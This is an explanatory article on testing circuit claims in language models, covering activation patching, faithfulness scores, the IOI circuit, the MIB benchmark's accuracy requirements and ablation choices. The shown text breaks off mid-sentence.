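# Testing circuit claims about language models: evidence that the model performs the task, the MIB benchmark, and disputes over correct localisation

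## What a circuit claim says and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by working out the computation inside it. Much of this work on language models consists of claims about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a particular task. Researchers test such a claim by overwriting some of the model's activations (the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer) and measuring how the answer changes.

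The most familiar example is the task of completing a sentence with the right name. A reader given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" will continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and looked for the circuit behind it in GPT-2 Small, a language model with roughly 120 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by present standards and can run on a laptop, which makes it practical to interfere with every part in turn.

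### Parts and connections

A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector. In GPT-2 Small, each vector is a list of 768 numbers, and twelve layers update the vectors in turn. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Each layer adds the outputs of its heads and MLP to the vectors, and the running total is called the residual stream (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). At the last position, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

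A component is any part of the model that a researcher can alter separately, such as a head, an MLP, or a single dimension of an activation. In a graph of the model, each component is a node, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that takes in its output. Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in the tenth layer receives the output of all nine layers before it, so edges link distant layers as well as neighbouring ones. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of these nodes and edges. Researchers decide how fine to make the graph. One study may treat a whole head as a single node while another gives it a separate node at each token position, and their circuits will then differ in size even if they describe the same mechanism.

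*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer to each prompt, and a measure of success. For IOI, Wang and colleagues generated the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and the correct answer is the name that the last clause does not repeat. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. A difference of 3 means the model gives the correct name about 20 times the probability of the wrong one (e³ ≈ 20).

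Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability or accuracy for two reasons. First, anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, so the measure isolates the choice between them. Second, components add to the residual stream, so each one contributes a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas the same addition can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, which may happen when an intervention simply damages the model.

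### One patching step

The basic experiment is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with another value and measures how the output changes. The replacement usually comes from a counterfactual input, a version of the prompt altered in a chosen way. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". The counterfactual changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the correct continuation becomes "John". GPT-2 Small gets both right, with a logit difference (Mary minus John throughout) of 3.337 on the original and −3.202 on the counterfactual.

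Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Run the original prompt and save the output of each component.
2. Run the counterfactual prompt and record the logit difference, here −3.202.
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the value saved in the first run. The later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.

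Suppose the logit difference in the last run is −1.57 (an invented number). The patch has moved the model (−1.57 + 3.202) / (3.337 + 3.202) = 0.25 of the way from the counterfactual answer back to the original one. A value of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 would mean this head's output was enough to fully restore the original preference. Repeating the last run for each of the 144 heads shows where in the model the difference between the two prompts matters.

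Patching detects only the components that respond to that difference. Both sentences should end with a name, so a head that predicts that some name comes next behaves the same way in both, and patching it has no effect. If the counterfactual instead uses three unrelated names, as in "John and Mary went to the shops, Alice gave", no name repeats, and patching picks up the components that detect the repetition in the original sentence.

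### Scoring a whole circuit

Testing a circuit means keeping its components as they are and ablating everything else by replacing the remaining activations with values that carry no information about the task. Zeros are the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues found that they gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model use an activation's average value as a sort of constant. They instead used average activations over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages preserve what the sentences share, such as grammar, but remove information about which name occurred where. They didn't average over the IOI sentences because those all contain a repeated name, and the average would have preserved that fact. Other researchers take the replacement values from a single counterfactual prompt so that the model processes only activations that actually occur.

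Once the rest of the model is ablated, the question is how much of the behaviour survives. The standard answer is a ratio called faithfulness, which *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced in the following form:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit (the model with every component ablated). A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

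For the pair of prompts above, the full model gives m(N) = 3.337. If the ablation takes its values from the counterfactual prompt, ablating everything reproduces the counterfactual run, so m(∅) = −3.202. A hypothetical circuit with m(C) = 2.68 then has a faithfulness of (2.68 + 3.202) / (3.337 + 3.202) = 0.90. If ablating everything by another method left the two names level, m(∅) would be 0, and a circuit with the same m(C) would score 2.68 / 3.337 = 0.80, because faithfulness is measured relative to m(∅).

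Scores can also exceed 1. GPT-2 Small contains heads that make the correct name less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. For example, an m(C) of 4.0 would give f = 1.10. This is a success if the aim is to find the parts that help with the task, but not if the aim is to reproduce what the model does. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, keeps the ratio but uses a separate score for each aim, CPR for the helpful parts and CMD for closeness to the model.

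### The original IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by function. Three classes are central. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name, leaving them to attend to "Mary". The Name Mover Heads copy whichever name they attend to into the output. The other classes include heads that help detect the repetition and heads that push against the correct answer.

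On IOI prompts, the full model had an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit came within 0.46 of this, reaching 87% of the full value. The circuit includes only attention heads because the experiments left the MLPs running throughout. GPT-2 Small cannot do the task without any of the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads do not do it alone.

### What a claim may assert

The claim "these heads are the IOI circuit" can mean that the heads are sufficient for the behaviour, that they are necessary for it, that no contributing component is missing, or that none of the heads is superfluous. A circuit can have some of these properties without the others.

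Faithfulness measures **sufficiency**, meaning that the circuit still does the task when the rest of the model is ablated. The word means something weaker when researchers apply it to a single patched component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". If the model runs on random words and a researcher restores only the neuron's output from the "Nobel Peace" run, the model predicts "Prize" again, because that output already includes the result of the upstream computation. The neuron is therefore sufficient to restore the answer, even though it is only one part of the circuit.

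Patching in the opposite direction, from the counterfactual into the original run, tests **necessity**. In the Nobel example this finds the neuron, the head and the embeddings of both words, because breaking any of them breaks the answer. The test works less well when other components can take over from the ones removed. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they removed all the Name Mover Heads at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They named the eight strongest of these Backup Name Mover Heads and included them in the circuit. A simple test of necessity would have made the heads that normally produce the answer look almost dispensable.

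Backups are also the reason to test a circuit for **completeness**. If a model has two identical pathways, either of which can produce the answer, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues devised a test that removes the same set of components K from the circuit and from the full model, and requires the two to still behave alike for every possible K inside the circuit. When K is the whole of the first pathway, the circuit has nothing left but the model can still produce the answer through the second, so the test reveals the missing pathway.

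There are too many subsets to test them all. The circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or one class at a time. But when they searched for bad cases, they found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They reported that the circuit, now the best known in the field, fails this hardest version of their test.

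Later work often uses a test that takes less compute, which ablates the circuit, leaves everything else running, and computes the same ratio for what is left. Arora and colleagues take 0 as the ideal result. This removal test checks whether the behaviour needs the circuit as a whole, but a circuit can pass it with working parts missing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses circuits as combinations of logic gates. Where either of two inputs is enough (an OR gate), the smallest perfectly faithful circuit keeps just one of them. Where both are required (an AND gate), the smallest circuit that passes the removal test also keeps just one, since removing either input stops the behaviour. A search for a small, faithful circuit will therefore tend to discard backups, and a search for a small circuit that passes the removal test will discard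 working parts, so passing both tests is much stronger evidence than passing only one.

**Minimality** requires every component to contribute to the circuit's performance. Removing one head at a time from an otherwise intact circuit is not a useful test, because backup heads can compensate for the missing one. For each head, Wang and colleagues instead looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal that head's contribution. They found such a set in every case, though some heads contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test whether a collection of components is sufficient and don't claim to have found the smallest one.

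### Three questions for a circuit claim

These tests mean little unless the model can do the task. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small preferred the correct name to the other one on 99.3% of IOI prompts, but this measure compares only two names. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let the model generate its own continuation on 300 IOI prompts and counted 79.7% correct. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object that changed hands was "the keys". A circuit identified as performing IOI may therefore perform a narrower task.

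A circuit's faithfulness score can depend on how the other heads are ablated. Zhang and colleagues rescored the 26-head circuit twice, using the same heads, model and task. Faithfulness was 0.956 when they replaced the other heads' activations with averages, and 0.644 when they replaced them with activations from individual sentences with three different names. At least one of those numbers is a poor guide to how much of the computation the circuit captures, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which.

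Even a sound faithfulness score may not identify the right circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, and the IOI work already contained an example. Wang and colleagues built a smaller version of their circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the correct answer. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the circuit they believed in was off by 0.46.

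## Establishing that the model performs the task

A circuit explains something the model does. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found account for GPT-2 Small's preference for "Mary" over "John". If the model had no such preference, there would be nothing to explain, but the search would still have produced a circuit. A researcher can patch every head of a model that can't do the task, keep the heads with the largest effects and compute a faithfulness score for them, and the score will look no different from one for a capable model.

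Mueller and colleagues therefore state that for an analysis in MIB to be meaningful, "the model generally should be able to perform the task well", and that it should also do well on the counterfactual prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on MIB, which applied this condition by scoring only combinations of model and task where the model reaches at least 75% accuracy.

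In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia, a family of models that comes with 154 saved copies (checkpoints) from different points in training. They measured each model's performance before they looked at its mechanisms, and they warn that circuits from early checkpoints, which do badly at the tasks, are "generally not meaningful".

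### Dividing by a small number

Researchers need to establish that the model performs the task partly because faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the gap between the full model's logit difference and the empty circuit's. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the empty circuit has 0. An error of 0.1 in the circuit's measured logit difference then changes faithfulness by 0.1 / 4.0 = 0.025, which hardly matters. If the full model's logit difference is only 0.1, the same error changes faithfulness by 1, so a circuit with a true faithfulness of 0 could be measured as having a faithfulness of 1.

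Errors in the denominator distort the score even more. Suppose a model's true logit difference is 0.1 and a circuit matches it exactly. The circuit scores 5 if a small sample of prompts puts the model's value at 0.02, and 0.56 if the sample puts it at 0.18. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes extremely poor scores on individual prompts to denominators close to zero.

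A search with a faithfulness target also has this problem. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reaches at least 80% of the full model's performance, using 70 sentences for IOI. If an early checkpoint had an average logit difference of 0.05 (an invented figure), the target would be 0.04, and an arbitrary set of edges could exceed it because of chance variation among the 70 sentences.

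Accuracy is only a proxy for the size of the denominator, and it can mislead in both directions. A model might prefer option A to option D by 2.0 logits whatever the question, so it correctly answers a question whose answer is A. If the ablation takes its values from a counterfactual version of the question whose answer is D, the empty circuit also has a logit difference of 2.0. The denominator is then zero and faithfulness is undefined. Checking accuracy on the counterfactual would reveal the problem, because the model answers that version incorrectly.

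A model can rank the right answer first by only a tiny margin. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) examines checkpoints of Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on simple multiple-choice questions. After 100,000 training steps the model already picked the right option nearly every time, but the logit gap between that option and the others became large only after much more training. The early checkpoint would pass an accuracy cut-off even though its small logit gap would make faithfulness scores noisy. It is better to report the average logit difference on the original and counterfactual prompts alongside accuracy.

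### Two ways to count a correct answer

MIB's circuit track has four tasks. Two are IOI and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. The third is a multiple-choice task in which the prompt contains a fact and a question about it ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), with four colours labelled A to D as options. The fourth is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions with four options each, split into an Easy and a Challenge set.

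Mueller and colleagues tested four models on them: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B from Alibaba, Gemma-2 2B from Google and Llama-3.1 8B from Meta. The number before "B" is the approximate number of parameters in billions. They counted correct answers in two ways. Under free generation, the model must produce the right answer from its entire vocabulary. Under ranked choice, they took the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Each cell below gives the free generation figure first and the ranked choice figure second. Arithmetic has only the first figure because it has no listed options.

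| Model | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.83 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.23 |

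GPT-2 Small's multiple-choice scores show why an accuracy figure needs a baseline. The model scores 0.06 under free generation, where it can answer with any of roughly 50,000 tokens, so this score isn't comparable with the 0.25 expected from guessing among the options. Ranked choice is the fairer test of whether the model can tell the options apart, and there it scores 0.30. The test set has only 50 questions, so the model got 15 right where a guesser would expect 12 or 13, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.44. The result is compatible with pure guessing and also with a weak but real ability. On ARC-Easy, which has 1,188 questions in the same format, GPT-2 Small scores 0.23, with an interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.25. The ARC-Easy questions are harder, but neither task shows any sign that the model can use the format.

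On IOI, the largest model, Llama, scores lowest by free generation, at 0.71, while Qwen, a sixteenth of its size, scores 0.99. By ranked choice, every model scores 1.00. Since Llama always ranks the right name above the wrong one, the tokens it produced in the other 29% of cases must have been neither name. One of MIB's sentences puts Nick and John in a car dealership and ends with "Nick offered a nail to", which could reasonably continue with "the salesman". Llama's lower score may therefore reflect how open-ended the sentences are more than any trouble with names.

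Llama on IOI passes a 75% cut-off under ranked choice but fails it by the other measure. Arad and colleagues scored this combination, so their rule holds for this task only under ranked choice. Using ranked choice is defensible because the logit difference also compares only the two names, as Mueller and colleagues point out. A researcher who relies on ranked choice can say that a circuit makes the model prefer "John" to "Nick". Saying that the circuit makes the model produce "John" is a stronger claim, and Llama often doesn't produce "John" on these sentences.

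The 75% cut-off is also sensitive to sampling. Qwen scores 0.73 on ARC-Easy and is absent from the scored combinations for that task. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to just over 0.75, so it might have qualified with a different sample of questions. A model's mechanisms don't change in any particular way at 75% accuracy, and a cut-off of this kind is best seen as a way to exclude clearly incapable models.

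### Accuracy on the counterfactuals

In a patching experiment, the model must also be able to answer the second prompt correctly. Otherwise, the researcher copies activations from a computation that went wrong.

MIB can alter its ARC questions by moving the correct answer to another position, replacing the letters A to D with the numbers 1 to 4, or replacing them with random letters such as D, H, M and E. Gemma scores 0.79 on the original ARC-Easy questions and 0.78 when either the answer moves or the labels change to numbers. Its score drops to 0.57 with random letters, and to 0.55 with random letters and a new position. Gemma therefore passes the 75% cut-off on the original questions but fails it on the two random-letter counterfactuals. If a researcher patched from these, more than 4 in 10 of the source runs would end in a wrong answer.

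The simple colour questions show the same pattern. Gemma and Qwen both score 1.00 on the original questions, but with random letters Gemma drops to 0.70 and Qwen to 0.52. Both models can still find a colour in the prompt, but they seem to have trouble giving an unusual letter as the answer.

Llama has a different weakness. It seems to do worse on the colour questions when the prompt contradicts what it learned in training. It scores between 0.90 and 0.98 when MIB changes only the labels or the position of the answer, but 0.70 when MIB swaps the object ("A banana is pink") and 0.72 when MIB swaps the colour ("Salmon meat is yellow"). When MIB swaps both, so that the statement is true again ("A banana is yellow"), the score returns to 0.96. Even with 50 questions per version, the gap between 0.70 and 0.96 is too large to be sampling noise. Mueller and colleagues don't comment on the pattern.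 They built the task to require no outside knowledge, but such knowledge apparently affects Llama's answers.

Accuracy cannot be measured on one of the benchmark's main counterfactuals. The circuit track ablates IOI with what MIB calls the "ABC" version, which replaces the repeated name with a third one. The car dealership sentence then ends with "Bob offered a nail to", and neither name is correct because Bob could be offering it to either Nick or John. A researcher can still check the average logit difference between the two names, which should be close to zero if the model treats them alike. A large value would mean that the model favours one name for a reason unrelated to the task, such as which name came first. The other IOI counterfactuals do have correct answers, and the models perform as well on them as on the original sentences.

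### Keeping only the correct answers

MIB's second track is about locating concepts inside the model, such as the position of the correct option. A researcher proposes that a certain activation holds this position, replaces its value with the one from a counterfactual prompt, and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. The prediction assumes that the model worked out the right position in both prompts. Mueller and colleagues therefore discard every example where the model gets the original prompt or any of its counterfactuals wrong.

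Keeping only the pairs a model answers correctly makes sense for a capable model that sometimes slips, but it doesn't make an incapable model capable. A model that guesses at random among four options gets both the original and the counterfactual right in 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of cases, or about 6%. On the 1,188 ARC-Easy questions, this would leave about 74 pairs, enough to run an experiment on, and the model's accuracy on them would be 100%.

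An experiment on those pairs could succeed even though the model is guessing. Mueller and colleagues point out that success is guaranteed if a researcher copies the entire activation at the last layer and last position. That activation determines the output, so the model must give the counterfactual's answer. The researcher would seem to have located the correct answer inside the network, but would have found only a guess that happened to be right.

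Reporting how many prompt pairs survive filtering can reveal that a model is guessing. On four-option questions, guessing produces a pass rate of about 6%. A model that always says "A" would pass no pairs in which the correct answer changes. The pass rate also shows how far the results apply. Gemma gets 0.55 of ARC-Easy questions right when the letters and the position both change, so at most 55% of examples can pass a filter that includes this counterfactual, and the results describe only those. MIB's concept track also tests Gemma on addition, where its accuracy is 0.65. None of the methods could find the carried 1 in Gemma's activations. With accuracy that low, it is hard to know whether the methods failed or the model has no dependable carrying procedure to find.

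Filtering works better as a second step. Wiegreffe and colleagues first looked for models that answer multiple-choice questions consistently. They asked each question in 12 versions, combining four positions for the correct answer with three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, 1/2/3/4 and Q/Z/R/X), and chose models that scored more than 20% above random on all their datasets. They then restricted their patching to pairs of prompts the model got right. Averaging over positions also ensured that a model that always chose the same letter would score 25%.

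### Choosing a model that can do multiple choice

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at circuit analysis on a large model. They studied how Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. They first checked whether it could answer them by testing versions with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting.

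The researchers scored each model both by the letter it gave and by the probability it gave to the text of each answer. The 1-billion-parameter model was near chance, with 25% by letter and 27% by text. The 70-billion model scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. The 7-billion model scored 26% by letter but 32% by text, which suggested to the researchers that it had some of the knowledge but couldn't match an answer to its letter.

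To test this, they wrote questions that need no knowledge. Each gave four meaningless fragments, such as "concent" and "rout", and asked which option corresponds to one of them. Only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance. The two smaller models had exactly the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so they had learned to answer with one of the four letters but not how to pick the correct one.

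Lieberum and colleagues therefore studied the 70-billion-parameter model, though a smaller one would have been far easier to work with. They used only six MMLU subjects on which it did particularly well, assuming this would make the circuit easier to identify. They found 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs, that recover almost all of the model's performance when patched together. Largely the same components turned up for the meaningless-fragment questions, which is good evidence that the circuit handles the choice of letter in general, not just for the six subjects.

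The researchers' explanation held up less well when they replaced the labels A to D with random letters. The key heads had seemed to look for the label at a given place in the list, such as the third, but this only partly predicted what they did with the new labels. Good performance with one set of labels therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation will hold for another.

Researchers can't infer from a model's size whether it can answer multiple-choice questions, so they have to test the particular model. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller Chinchillas failed because such questions are rare in their training data, and that the task is not especially hard. MIB's results support them. Qwen-2.5 has half a billion parameters, fewer than the smallest Chinchilla, and answers all of the colour questions correctly.

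Scoring 32%, 7 points above chance, also doesn't show that the model understands the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave language models only the answer options from multiple-choice tests and found high accuracy, with little sign that the models had memorised the tests. The paper considers other explanations. Some options may be more likely in general, or one may stand out from the rest, such as an even number among three odd ones. A model might also guess the question from the options.

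This could explain some of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model's 7 points. The same concern applies to ARC, which consists of real exam questions. If a model scored 50% when given only the answer options, a circuit that reproduces its answers might involve little knowledge of science. The baseline for such a task should be the model's accuracy without the question, if that is higher than chance.

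### Mechanisms that exist before the accuracy does

A serious objection to the requirement is that a model that performs badly might still contain a mechanism, and excluding such models would prevent anyone from finding it.

The clearest example is a very small one-layer transformer (the architecture that language models use), which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its task was to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call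 grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and uses trigonometric identities to combine the two angles into the angle for the sum. It then scores every possible answer c with terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the two inputs. The cosine is largest when c is the correct answer. The network does this for five values of k, called frequencies, so that the five waves add up at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. When the researchers removed any of the five frequencies from the logits, the network got worse. When they removed everything except the five, its loss fell by 70%, so the rest was only getting in the way.

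They then used two measures to look back at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the five frequencies, and excluded loss measures how well it does on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Up to epoch 1,400 the network memorised, and removing the five frequencies did no harm. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 its ordinary loss barely changed on either the training pairs or the unseen ones, but it did increasingly well with the five frequencies alone and increasingly badly without them. Performance on the unseen pairs improved only after that, while the network was losing its memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the process as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, in which the generalising circuit wins because training penalises large weights and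 it can work with smaller ones.

So the mechanism was forming for thousands of epochs while test accuracy remained low. A 75% cut-off on the unseen pairs would have excluded the network throughout that period, so the objection is correct that the cut-off would have missed a real mechanism.

During that time, however, the network answered every training pair correctly, and the excluded loss shows that those answers increasingly depended on the five frequencies. A researcher could therefore have claimed at epoch 9,000 that the network gets its training pairs right partly by adding angles. It would have been false to claim that the network can add modulo 113, because it couldn't do so for most pairs.

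Nanda and colleagues also knew what to look for only because they had already studied the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone with only the network from epoch 5,000 would not have known which five frequencies to keep. The case shows that a mechanism can form before a model becomes accurate, but it doesn't offer a way to identify one in a model that never becomes accurate.

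There is less evidence from language models. Tigges and colleagues found that, in the Pythia models, the heads that copy the correct name in IOI appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models become able to do the task. However, they scored only heads that belonged to the circuit at each checkpoint. Their evidence for the period just before the ability appears therefore comes from the early circuits that they consider unreliable, so I would put little weight on the "just before".

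### Knowing the answer and giving the letter

A model may also fail at a task because it lacks only one of the abilities involved. To answer a multiple-choice question, it has to work out the answer and then give the matching letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues separated these two abilities using colour questions whose prompts contain the answer, a type of question MIB later adopted. Every model they tested could repeat the colour when asked for it directly, so any mistake on the multiple-choice version had to come from the format.

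Olmo 7B learned the multiple-choice format abruptly, with its accuracy on the colour questions rising from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some checkpoints that scored near 100% on these questions still did poorly on harder benchmarks, so anyone who tested them only on those benchmarks would have wrongly concluded that they couldn't do multiple choice.

The later, instruction-tuned version of the model seems to use the same mechanism for easy and hard questions. When the researchers patched its activations on the colour questions, layer 24 had the decisive effect on which letter it chose. The same layer was decisive on HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage and is much less accurate. Low accuracy on HellaSwag therefore doesn't mean the letter-choosing mechanism is missing or broken.

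As with grokking, the solution is to describe the behaviour more narrowly. The colour questions show that Olmo chooses the letter matching an answer almost perfectly. A circuit for that behaviour therefore meets the requirement, but the model's performance doesn't support claiming a circuit for "answering HellaSwag questions".

Even the narrower behaviour depends on the labels. When Q, Z, R and X replace A to D, Olmo at first gives some probability to A to D, although those letters don't appear in the prompt, and switches to the correct letters only at layer 29. A researcher who tested only A to D would miss this switch.

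A researcher may narrow the claim, but the requirement still excludes a behaviour defined by the model's own answers. For example, GPT-2 Small got 15 of MIB's 50 colour questions right, and one could define the behaviour as answering those 15, but on new questions of the same kind its accuracy would fall back to around 30%. A researcher can write down descriptions such as "colour questions labelled A to D" and "pairs from the training set" beforehand, then test them on new examples or a new run. Lieberum and colleagues selected six MMLU subjects for their high scores, which is a borderline case, but new questions on the same subjects would settle whether the ability is real.

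### What to report before looking for a circuit

A reader can judge whether there is a behaviour to explain from five pieces of information:

1. The baseline. This is 25% for a choice among four options and 50% for a choice between two names. For real exam questions, it should also include the model's accuracy when it sees only the options.
2. The sample size, including how many pairs remain after any filtering. To measure an accuracy of around 30% to within 5 points takes about 320 prompts.
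3. The answer format: whether the model had to generate the answer or only rank the options, which labels the prompts used, and how accuracy changes with different labels.
4. Accuracy on each kind of counterfactual in the experiment, together with the average logit difference on both the original and the counterfactual prompts. If a counterfactual has no correct answer, the logit difference has to suffice.
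5. A confidence interval for each accuracy, whose lower end should lie above the baseline or cut-off. With 50 prompts, a model needs 44 correct answers before the lower end of its 95% interval exceeds 75%.

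## Choosing the comparison and scoring a circuit

After confirming that the model can do the task, a researcher can score a proposed circuit. The score depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model, as the two very different results for the 26-head IOI circuit showed. MIB makes scores comparable by testing all circuits with the same settings. It also scores each discovery method on circuits of many sizes, because a method that finds good large circuits may find poor small ones.

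### Six choices behind one score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, took circuits that other researchers had published and retested them under different settings. They list six choices that go into any such test:

1. How finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or single neurons.
2. Whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives.
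3. What value to put in place of the original activation.
4. Whether to ablate at every token position or only at some.
5. Whether to run the original prompt and remove information, or run the counterfactual and restore it.
6. Whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way, so the studies' faithfulness figures were not directly comparable.

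For IOI, Miller and colleagues varied the second, third and fourth choices. The original test ablated nodes at specific positions, using averages, and gave a score of 87%. Ablating edges instead raised the score substantially. Using activations from individual sentences gave lower scores than using averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every position also lowered the score. Scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit prefers the wrong name, to above 100%. Ablating edges at specific positions most closely matches the original claim, because Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads at particular positions, but it gave a median score well over 100%.

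The score also depends on details of the calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages when they divided for each prompt first and then averaged the results. The score rose steadily as they used more sentences to compute the replacement averages.

Scores varied from prompt to prompt even when the settings stayed the same. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the denominator is close to zero. A circuit can therefore average 87% and still behave quite unlike the model on many prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

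They found similar sensitivity in two other circuits, one for completing the documentation of Python functions and one for recalling facts about athletes. According to a forum summary of the work, also titled *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, more precise tests show that the IOI and documentation circuits are much less faithful than reported.

### What to put in place of the missing parts

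Some of this variation arises because different settings test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose workings are known because a compiler built it from a written program. At each position in a string, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the head uses only the position of each character from that edge.

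If a researcher ablates that edge with the activation from another string, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every string, and the edge seems unnecessary. If the researcher uses zeros, the position information disappears and the edge turns out to be essential. Both results are correct because, as Miller and colleagues put it, "The ablation partly determines the task." Here, the choice of ablation determines whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

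The same thing happens whenever part of a model has a constant, non-zero output on every prompt of a task. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a circuit that omits this part will probably score very badly if the part's output is replaced with zeros, and very well if it is replaced with activations from other prompts. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros if the circuit should include whatever decides that a name comes next, and averages if the researcher wants to take that for granted.

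Another drawback of zeros is that the model may never have encountered them in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt a model. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later components treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurs naturally. If a head's activation comes from a sentence about Alice while the rest of the model is processing one about Mary, the model may fail because of the conflict, even if it didn't need that head's own information, so a test of importance should measure only the effect of deletion.

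To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace each ablated activation with a learned constant, a method they call optimal ablation. They choose the constant a* that keeps the altered model's predictions closest to the original ones:

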